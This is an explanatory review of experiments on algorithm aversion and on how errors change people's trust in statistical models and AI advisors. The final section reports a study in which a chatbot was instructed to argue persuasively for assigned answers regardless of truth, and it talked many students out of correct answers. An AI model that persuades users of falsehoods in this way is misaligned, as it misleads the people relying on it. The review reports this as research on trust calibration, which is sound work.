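The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for airline traffic, where the humans were off by about eight ranks on average and the model by about four. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. Even those who had seen the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

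The 40-percentage-point drop in the student task is not typical. *Replication report resources*, a set of course notes on replicating the paper, puts the effect in the larger airline study at about 14 points. Dietvorst and colleagues also disclose that they ran that study because some similar earlier ones had given weaker results and they wanted to be sure the finding was not due to chance.

### Was choosing the human a mistake?

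Participants were right to lower their trust in the model. Each hit earned $1, so the average bonuses imply that the model scored a hit for about 18% of students and the participants for about 14%. People who had seen neither perform expected 47% and 37%, respectively. Seeing the model's errors made participants' estimates of its hit rate more accurate, though still too high.

Whether to choose the model depends on how it compares with the human, and 15 students are too few to show much about that. If the hits are independent, the model would score more of them than the participant in only about 52% of such rounds, the same number in 19% and fewer in 29%. Each round would need nearly 300 students for the model to come out ahead nine times in ten. The average size of the errors is more informative. The paper's figures imply that, of the 90 people who saw both forecasters in the original student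 study, 61 saw the model make smaller errors on average, while the other 29 had some reason to prefer their own forecasts.

But 69 of the 90 chose themselves. Inconclusive results are a poor reason to go from favouring the model by almost two to one, as the control group did, to favouring oneself by more than three to one. After the model missed most of its targets, participants could reasonably have given less weight to the researchers' praise of it and become less sure that it was better. But that hardly justifies choosing their own forecasts after seeing them do worse. The case for doing so is weaker still in the airline task, where more than 90% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

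The model missed most of its targets, which suggests that students' success is hard to predict, so people who saw only its forecasts should have lowered their expectations of themselves too. They cut the share of hits they expected from the model from 47% to 28%, but their estimate for themselves fell only from 37% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw only their own misses made the opposite mistake, becoming more pessimistic about themselves but still expecting the model to be right about half the time.

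Across the five studies, most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. This was consistent with their stated beliefs, since someone who thinks two forecasters are equally good expects to lose nothing by choosing either. They may have favoured the human because doing so cost little. Participants in the original student study gave up an average of 40 cents by relying on themselves, and some may have been happy to pay that to have their own judgement count. The five-point confidence scale could also have missed a slight preference. The researchers asked about confidence only after people had chosen, so some people may have given answers that justified their choice.

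### Why people gave up on the model

In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, participants thought the model more likely than the human to produce a perfect forecast. This doesn't support the old explanation that people abandon algorithms because they know algorithms will err but believe humans can be perfect. Participants also expected far too much of both. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would get 17 right themselves, but the real figures were about six and two.

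People expected about 15 exact answers from the model after seeing it perform, and about eight from themselves after seeing their own performance. Both estimates had halved, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that people learn more from an algorithm's mistakes than from a human's. The confidence ratings support that conclusion better. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that made the comparison, but seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the larger airline study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to give an exact answer, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most of this group chose the model even after seeing it perform, so "abandon" is too strong a word for what they did.

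Participants also thought humans were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Their average ratings were between 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant equal and 5 meant that the human was much better. That is a fair view of a fixed formula, but it should not have affected their bets, because nobody received feedback to learn from during the paid forecasts.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti offered another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 people. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. In an example from Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between one that is off by 10 and one that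 is off by 12.

People can prefer the less accurate forecaster if they have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 9, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half. The algorithm's average error is smaller, 9 against 10. But if annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 3 units of annoyance each time and the human causes about 2.2 on average. In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, people choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one more likely to give a near-perfect answer, although it was also more likely to be far off. People were also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict, since greater uncertainty reduces any forecaster's chance of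 being exactly right.

This preference can be sensible when a small error is as bad as a large one, as when a traveller misses the last train by ten minutes rather than forty. But a shop that orders too much stock usually loses more the further its forecast was out. Participants in the original student study were paid only for near-perfect forecasts, but the model produced more of those too. Diminishing sensitivity also fits the airline results poorly, because people there turned away from the model while still thinking it more likely than themselves to be exact. It explains why people avoid algorithms in unpredictable fields better than it explains how these participants reacted to seeing one err.

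Dietvorst has also suggested that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough to replace it. In one of the studies that Chicago Booth describes, participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They then stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They should have asked whether it would beat the human. Such a default would explain why people chose the human when the two were tied. A visible error may then matter because it shows that the algorithm misses the target, even if it doesn't show whether the human would come closer.

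How much more harshly people judge an algorithm's mistake than a human's can depend on which one is presented as the default. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) described a college test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. The 594 participants rated the mistake and their concern about it on six-point scales. When human officers were described as the established method, the algorithm's failure received an average rating of 5.01 and the officer's identical failure 4.23. When algorithms were described as the established method, the averages were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank mostly because people judged the officer more harshly, as they were hardly more forgiving of the algorithm.

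### Letting people adjust the forecast

In the 2015 studies, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none of them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey relaxed that rule in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

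How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In another study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of 1.3. Such small changes can have made little difference to accuracy, but being allowed to make them led many more people to use a model that forecast better than they did.

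These participants knew the model's average error but had not yet seen it make a mistake. In a further study, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, either unchanged or with adjustments, and then learned how far off those forecasts had been. More than 80% of every group still chose to use the model for the next ten, most of them with adjustments. Of those who had been free to adjust it in the first round, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been free to. In the second round, people who could make only small adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. Because people chose their own methods, some of these differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

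People want some control over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered people forecasts from either a model or another person, both with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Being able to adjust the forecasts raised use of the model's from 46% to 69% and use of the other person's from 21% to 41%. Without adjustment, people were more than twice as willing to use the model's forecasts, even though they knew both advisors were equally imperfect. If people simply tolerated error less in machines, they should have preferred the person's forecasts.

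### When people prefer the algorithm

The opposite tendency, giving more weight to the same advice when it seems to come from an algorithm, is called algorithm appreciation. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people. The results were similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). The 119 researchers whom the team asked to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment expected people to favour the human advice.

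In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst's team but showed participants no forecasts before they chose. 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. The 66% is close to the 65% of Dietvorst's control group who chose the model in the student task. The two papers' results are therefore consistent on how people treat an algorithm they have not yet seen make a mistake.

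Seventy professionals who worked in American national security were less receptive. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. They had not seen any errors, so errors cannot explain their resistance.

Logg and colleagues argue that people often have to act before they can learn how accurate an algorithm is, as with long-range forecasts of climate or politics. The appreciation results are more relevant to those decisions. They also cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

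### Replications and longer experience

The course notes list one published replication of the larger airline study, Jung and Seiter (2021), which found an effect of similar size. About 14 percentage points is therefore a better estimate than 40 of how much a visible error reduces the share of people who use a statistical model, at least when they must accept or reject it outright.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller's *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* followed people through a series of forecasting decisions to see how they recovered from a good advisor's bad advice. The results did not confirm the expected aversion. But the experiment had only 87 participants and could easily have missed an effect as modest as the one in the airline task.

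Longer experience seems to help. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with a forecasting computer available, and concluded that experience reduced their aversion. The working paper of the same title suggests that aversion is closely related to overconfidence, which repeated feedback and money at stake can reduce. In Dietvorst's student study, people made one binding choice after 15 examples. People who decide again in every round can see how a hasty rejection hurt their forecasts and reverse it.

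Overconfidence also seems to have played a part in one of the 2015 studies, in which 206 people saw both forecasters predict students' success. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some of them for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within five. These people were more confident in their own forecasts than people with stricter targets were, but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often. People may therefore be more likely to drop an advisor after an error when the task looks easy enough to do themselves.

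### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict arises because researchers use "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. Sunstein and Gaffe's *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) distinguishes preferring humans when algorithms generally perform better from "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which is better. People can show the softer forms without having seen an algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when it was about the effect of seeing one err.

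Different measures can also produce opposite findings from the same attitude. Suppose a woman moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way towards another person's. Measured by weight of advice, she shows algorithm appreciation. If she must choose between her own estimate and the algorithm's, she may well keep her own, because her preferred answer is slightly closer to her own estimate. An experiment that offered only that choice would classify her as averse. *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managerial forecasting whose title states its conclusion, replaced the usual test, which asks people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's.

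Aversion to algorithms can disappear when people judge answers without having their own to defend. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had produced each one. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

How people feel about an error is different from whether they will keep relying on whoever made it. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) compared 250 people's reactions to minor and serious errors by humans and by AI. Human errors drew stronger negative emotions, whether they were minor or serious. Tariq and his co-authors found that people judged the algorithm more harshly, but their questions were about how serious the error was and how worrying it would be to keep using whoever made it. These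 findings are compatible, because people can be angry with a colleague who should have known better and still consult them the next day, or can calmly stop using a program that got something wrong. Neither experiment measured whether people followed the next piece of advice.

A meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favourable than one responding to the human alternative about 56% of the time. The paper describes consumers' resistance to AI as strongly dependent on context, fast-changing, and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

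*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan, where one of its authors works. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not need personalisation. Most of this literature concerns AI in general, not AI that has just failed, but the framework suggests that a visible mistake could turn appreciation into aversion if the AI no longer seems more capable than humans.

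The drop may have been so much larger for students than for airlines partly because participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually. They saw no such advantage in the airline task, where the forecasts were about states. People may have given up on the model more readily when they already considered it too impersonal for the job. However, the model also outperformed the human forecasters by a much larger margin in the airline task, which could explain the smaller drop just as well.

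## Which mistakes cost an AI advisor the most trust?

Two equally wrong answers can lower trust by very different amounts. In experiments, people rated an advisor lower when they had acted on its wrong advice, or when a person would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Confident errors also did lasting damage to trust. But people who rated an advisor lower were not always less willing to use it.

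### Trust from one trial to the next

Researchers who ask about trust only at the end of an experiment can't tell which mistake lowered it, so in 1992 Lee and Moray had people rate their trust after every trial in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang and colleagues recount that operators could run the plant's two pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They completed 60 trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each fault. Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as a function of trust after the previous one, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In such a model, a single fault still lowers trust several trials later.

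The pumps failed only twice, whereas the aid in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition task gave wrong advice on 10%, 20% or 30% of the 40 trials. The table shows the average change in trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other combinations of answers almost never occurred.

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
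| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice. Most of that difference can be explained without bias. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 71 out of 100. If that figure is treated as a probability, Bayes' rule implies that an error should lower trust about 2.4 times as much as a correct answer raises it.

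The gap between −3.7 and −5.0 is harder to justify. In both cases the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, and the cases differed only in whether the person switched to the aid's answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to outcome bias, with participants partly forgiving an error that did no harm. Part of the gap may also exist because people were probably more likely to switch when they trusted the aid, and so had more trust to lose.

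Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 when it had been right. Yang and colleagues also call this contrast effect a bias, but it can be sensible, because advice that corrects a person's mistake suggests the aid can handle pictures the person finds hard. Wrong advice also lowered trust slightly more when the person's first answer had been right, though that difference could be due to chance.

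The danger that an error creates can affect people's judgement even when they know that the AI can't assess danger. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants trackside scenes in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. A video explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not tell whether they were at risk. Yet people's position relative to the tracks affected ratings more than any other factor in the three experiments. Participants had to judge how often the AI misses people, and a missed person's position is weak evidence of that, although a safety inspector would have good reason to care whether the person was on the tracks or on a platform.

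### A model of rising and falling trust

Guo and Yang model these changes in trust with the beta distribution from the earlier calculations, in which trust is s / (s + f). But each success now adds a weight w_s to s instead of 1, and each failure adds a different weight w_f to f. Both weights can vary from person to person, and the failure weight was larger for most people in the data.

One illustration in the paper uses weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose a user with those weights starts at s = 140 and f = 60, then sees two right answers, a wrong one and another right one:

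start: 140 / (140 + 60) = 70.0%

right: 160 / (160 + 60) = 72.7%

right: 180 / (180 + 60) = 75.0%

wrong: 180 / (180 + 110) = 62.1%

right: 200 / (200 + 110) = 64.5%

After the error, it takes eight right answers in a row for the user's trust to return to 75%. If both weights were 20, the error would have lowered trust only to 69.2%, and three right answers would have restored it.

Unequal weights also have a permanent effect. If the advisor is right with probability r, trust eventually settles at

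r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights, trust settles at r, the share of the time the advisor is right. With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust in an advisor that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%, and more experience doesn't close the gap. Yang and colleagues' participants ended with average trust of 82, 74 and 57 in aids that were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If those ratings had settled, a failure weight between 1.4 and 2 times the success weight would produce them. This estimate is rough at best, because someone who rates their trust at 82 out of 100 may not expect 82% of the answers to be right.

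Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. It fitted some people much better than others: most adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts, but the trust of "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported almost no trust throughout. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same three groups among 130 people whose threat detector was right only 62–70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. They tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology before they began. An average fall of four points after an error therefore combines people who barely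 reacted, some because they had almost no trust to lose, with people whose trust fell sharply.

The model gives every failure equal weight, so it can't account for why one wrong answer reduces trust more than another. That difference depends partly on what people think the mistake reveals about the advisor.

### Why an easy mistake looks worse

Suppose a strong maths student gets 1% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones wrong, while a weak student gets 20% and 80% wrong. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to get an easy problem wrong, but less than three times as likely to get a hard one wrong, so a teacher is right to worry more about a mistake on an easy problem.

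Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people reason about AI in the same way, although the problems that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for AI. They call this human projection and write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

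A test of this idea used 414 school maths problems. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about as often on problems that nearly everyone solves as on those that most people miss. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest and underestimated it on the hardest.

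In the next stage, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, then re-estimated its chances of solving another. A failure lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy for humans, but the extra penalty was modest. The researchers' estimates imply that failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong lowered participants' estimates by about five percentage points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. Difficulty had about twice as much influence after a success, so participants were more impressed when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than put off when it failed an easy one. The design may have understated the penalty, because the second estimate was always about a hard problem and some participants may have thought that failing an easy one had little bearing on it.

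A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData, found larger effects. Dewey sometimes misunderstands the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux picked pairs of real conversations in which parents had judged both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding more reasonable than the other. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is closer to the question than advice on baby food.

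About 450 current or expectant parents saw the reasonable mistakes and about 450 saw the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence than later use.

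Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the parents inferred too much from a bizarre mistake. But the parents had just watched it fail and had little way of knowing how good it usually was. A system that answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food might well have a fault that affects other answers. The parents' mistake, if they made one, was to assume that a strange misunderstanding is as good a guide to a chatbot's overall quality as to a paediatrician's.

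Projection can also make people rely on AI too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a maths problem. The AI solved 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones, while humans solved 78% and 23%, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. People who see an AI succeed where humans fail may therefore conclude that it can solve any easy problem, and be more surprised when it gets one wrong.

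People make the same kinds of inference outside mathematics. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected nearly 19,000 examples of people generalising from a language model's answer to one question to how it would do on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

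After seeing an AI answer one question, most people didn't change their estimate of how it would do on another when the two questions were picked at random. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimate. Across a sample of 10,000 pairs, the predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The gap is more informative than either figure because the researchers deliberately collected more of the pairs that change people's minds. In one of their examples, a right answer to a basic question about colour probably wouldn't change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to.

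Vafa and colleagues also compared these inferences with how eight models performed. When people used a model if they thought its answer was more likely right than wrong, their expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When they used a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last, though only narrowly (it scored 0.379, and the best model 0.392), because people had seen it succeed and expected too much of it elsewhere. Those models are now several generations old, so the ranking matters less than the reason for it.

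### When easy mistakes did not cost more

If mistakes on easy tasks look so bad, people should pay less for a tool that makes them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 Americans and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

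Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and used the tool, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

Bids fell less than the error rates alone would suggest. People who took the demonstration at face value, and cared only about average winnings, would have valued the tool at $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had to write their own instructions, which may explain why they bid less than that overall. But even if they thought this would cut the tool's chances of success by 40%, the average bid should have fallen from $0.27 to $0.15, twice as far as it did. Participants were not necessarily complacent, because if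 their initial opinion of the tool carried as much weight as ten observed answers, ten demonstrations should have moved them only halfway towards the demonstrated error rate.

Errors on simple diagrams cost about one cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to cost clearly more.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered trust by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. On a $0.50 reward, that is 2.5 cents. The diagram experiment was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size, but its results are evidence against a large one.

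Several differences between the experiments may also have reduced the penalty. Participants in the maths experiment saw one answer and had to guess what it implied. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten answers, roughly in order of difficulty, and then a summary, so they could see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly.

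The choice of measure also matters. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, the diagram participants did become more negative after easy errors than after hard ones. They may have thought worse of AI without thinking it worth much less money. The parents in the Dewey experiment, by contrast, had the articles as a free alternative, so even a small loss of trust could lead them to choose the articles instead.

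People may also be getting used to AI that fails on simple things. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who did so more often showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this while exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a dedicated test.

A mistake on an easy task may reveal only a narrow weakness. As Anthis and colleagues note, AI systems can summarise vast amounts of text yet fail to count the letters in common words. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount letters has good reason to trust it less with spelling, but much less reason to doubt its summary of a contract, even though an adult who made the same mistake would seem careless in general.

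### Early errors

An early error should lower trust more than a late one, because the user has less experience to weigh against it. In Guo and Yang's model, with the same weights and starting point as before, an error on the first answer lowers trust from 70% to 56%. After 20 correct answers, trust is 90%, and an error reduces it to 83%. The immediate drop is twice as large for the early error, but after 20 correct answers and one error, trust is 83% regardless of their order.

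That holds only if the user keeps using the advisor. Someone who gives up after an early mistake never sees the correct answers that would have followed, so their trust stays at its lowest point.

People seem to form their views of an advisor early. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many an AI or another person would get right. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who learned the real scores after each set changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After the last set, they still rated the better AIs about 0.6 questions higher than human players who had done about equally well.

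An AI's first mistakes therefore tend to come when people have high expectations based on little experience, which is also when Bayes' rule calls for the largest drop in trust. The trivia experiment supports the model's prediction only indirectly, because it tracked opinions over time but didn't give some people an error early and others the same error late.

### Confident errors

When an advisor says how sure it is, the user has to judge its confidence figures as well as its answers. Suppose the figures are either accurate or meaningless, and that if they are meaningless, 30% of its answers are wrong whatever figure it gives. If the figures are accurate, only 5% of answers marked "95% sure" are wrong. An error on one of those answers is then six times as likely if the figures are meaningless, so it should lower the user's trust in them. An error on an answer marked "55% sure" should slightly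 raise that trust, because it is more likely if the figures are accurate (45% against 30%).

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied confident errors with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. Each time, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and tended to be more confident when it was right. A second group saw the same kind of answers except on questions 11 to 15, which the AI got wrong with 70–100% confidence.

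After those five errors, participants bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the control group. They also became worse at judging which answers were right, with 78% accuracy compared with the control group's 89%. A third group instead saw five correct answers given with very low confidence, and their bets fell much less. From then on, the control group won 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for the group that had seen underconfident answers and 4.0 for the group that had seen overconfident errors.

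In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. The table shows winnings from the 19th question to the end.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | $1.58 |
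| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | $1.18 |

The effect of a single confident error could be due to chance. Three or more confident errors clearly lowered participants' bets, but errors after the fifth did not lower them further. Bets hardly recovered, even after more than 25 questions on which the AI's confidence figures were informative again. Some caution was reasonable, because an AI that has suddenly gone wrong five times in a row may do so again. But the caution was expensive, since participants passed up winnings on answers they could have judged fairly well.

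The experiment does not isolate the effect of the AI's confidence, because no group saw five wrong answers in a row with low confidence. Part of the damage may have come from the run of errors rather than from how sure the AI appeared. Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a lower bet means they were less sure of their own judgement of the AI, not necessarily that they trusted it less.

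### From one AI system to another

A mistake can also reduce trust in advisors that did not make it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies in which 3,724 people learned about failures in public services, such as errors in calculating benefits. People who read about an algorithm's failure generalized more strongly to a different algorithm than people who read about a human employee's failure did to a different employee.

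Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how alike the members of each group seem. When 300 people rated how much they shared a group with various agents, human employees scored 5.3 on a seven-point scale and algorithms 1.9. People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own, and someone who thinks all algorithms are much the same will treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others. The researchers found support for this explanation when they measured how uniform people thought each group was and when they drew attention to differences within the groups.

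The plant operators whom Lee and See described still trusted the other controllers after one failed, but they had used each of them. A person who reads about a faulty benefits algorithm has usually never knowingly dealt with another one, and so has little else by which to judge such algorithms.

How far distrust should spread from one AI system to another depends on what the systems have in common. Government agencies hire different contractors or build their own software, so Longoni and colleagues think the agencies' systems are unlikely to be much alike. But if two chatbots run on the same underlying model, a fault in the model can affect both. Users often can't tell how much two systems have in common.

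People who use public services often can't choose another advisor. Someone who distrusts the algorithm that calculates unemployment benefits, for example, can decide not to apply. Longoni and colleagues warn that a failure in one agency's system may create distrust that keeps people from claiming help from another agency.

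## What happens when users cannot tell that the advice was wrong?

In most of the experiments so far, participants learned whether the advisor had been right. Chatbot users often don't. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback by having people talk to chatbots that were right every time, half the time or never. Without feedback, participants relied on a chatbot that was always wrong about as much as on one that was always right.

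### Learning from five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions were tricky, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The students in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so the share of people who switched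 measures its influence.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation with a chatbot, and the fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. On that question, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had been wrong four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students this unsure would have switched by chance, so the chatbot still had some influence after four straight errors. Experiment 2 repeated the test with 128 students who received no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

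The two experiments took place at different times, so in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the final test harder. For each student, the fifth question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only one-line hints naming the chatbot's recommended answer, with no conversations. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

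| The chatbot's first four answers | Feedback | After a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, students were about three times as likely to follow the chatbot with the perfect record as the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the one that had always been wrong slightly more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints (42% against 17% overall), but the chatbot's record clearly mattered for hints too. Students seem to have learned how reliable the chatbot's answers were, whether or not it explained them.

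Feedback also made some students worse off on the last question. A chatbot with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of a correct answer when they knew about that record, compared with 38% when they did not. It was still reasonable for the students who knew to follow the chatbot, because it had just corrected two answers they had been sure of, and 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong.

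### Should four errors have ended its influence?

Some of the 61% of students who switched in Experiment 1 may have had good reason to, although the figure looks like blind trust. The feedback had also shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Suppose a student starts with 95% trust in the chatbot and gives that belief the weight of ten observed answers. Four errors lower it to 9.5 / 14 = 68%. If the student thinks their own answer to the last question has a 60% chance of being right, and the two judgements are independent, the chatbot's answer is still slightly more likely to be correct (58%).

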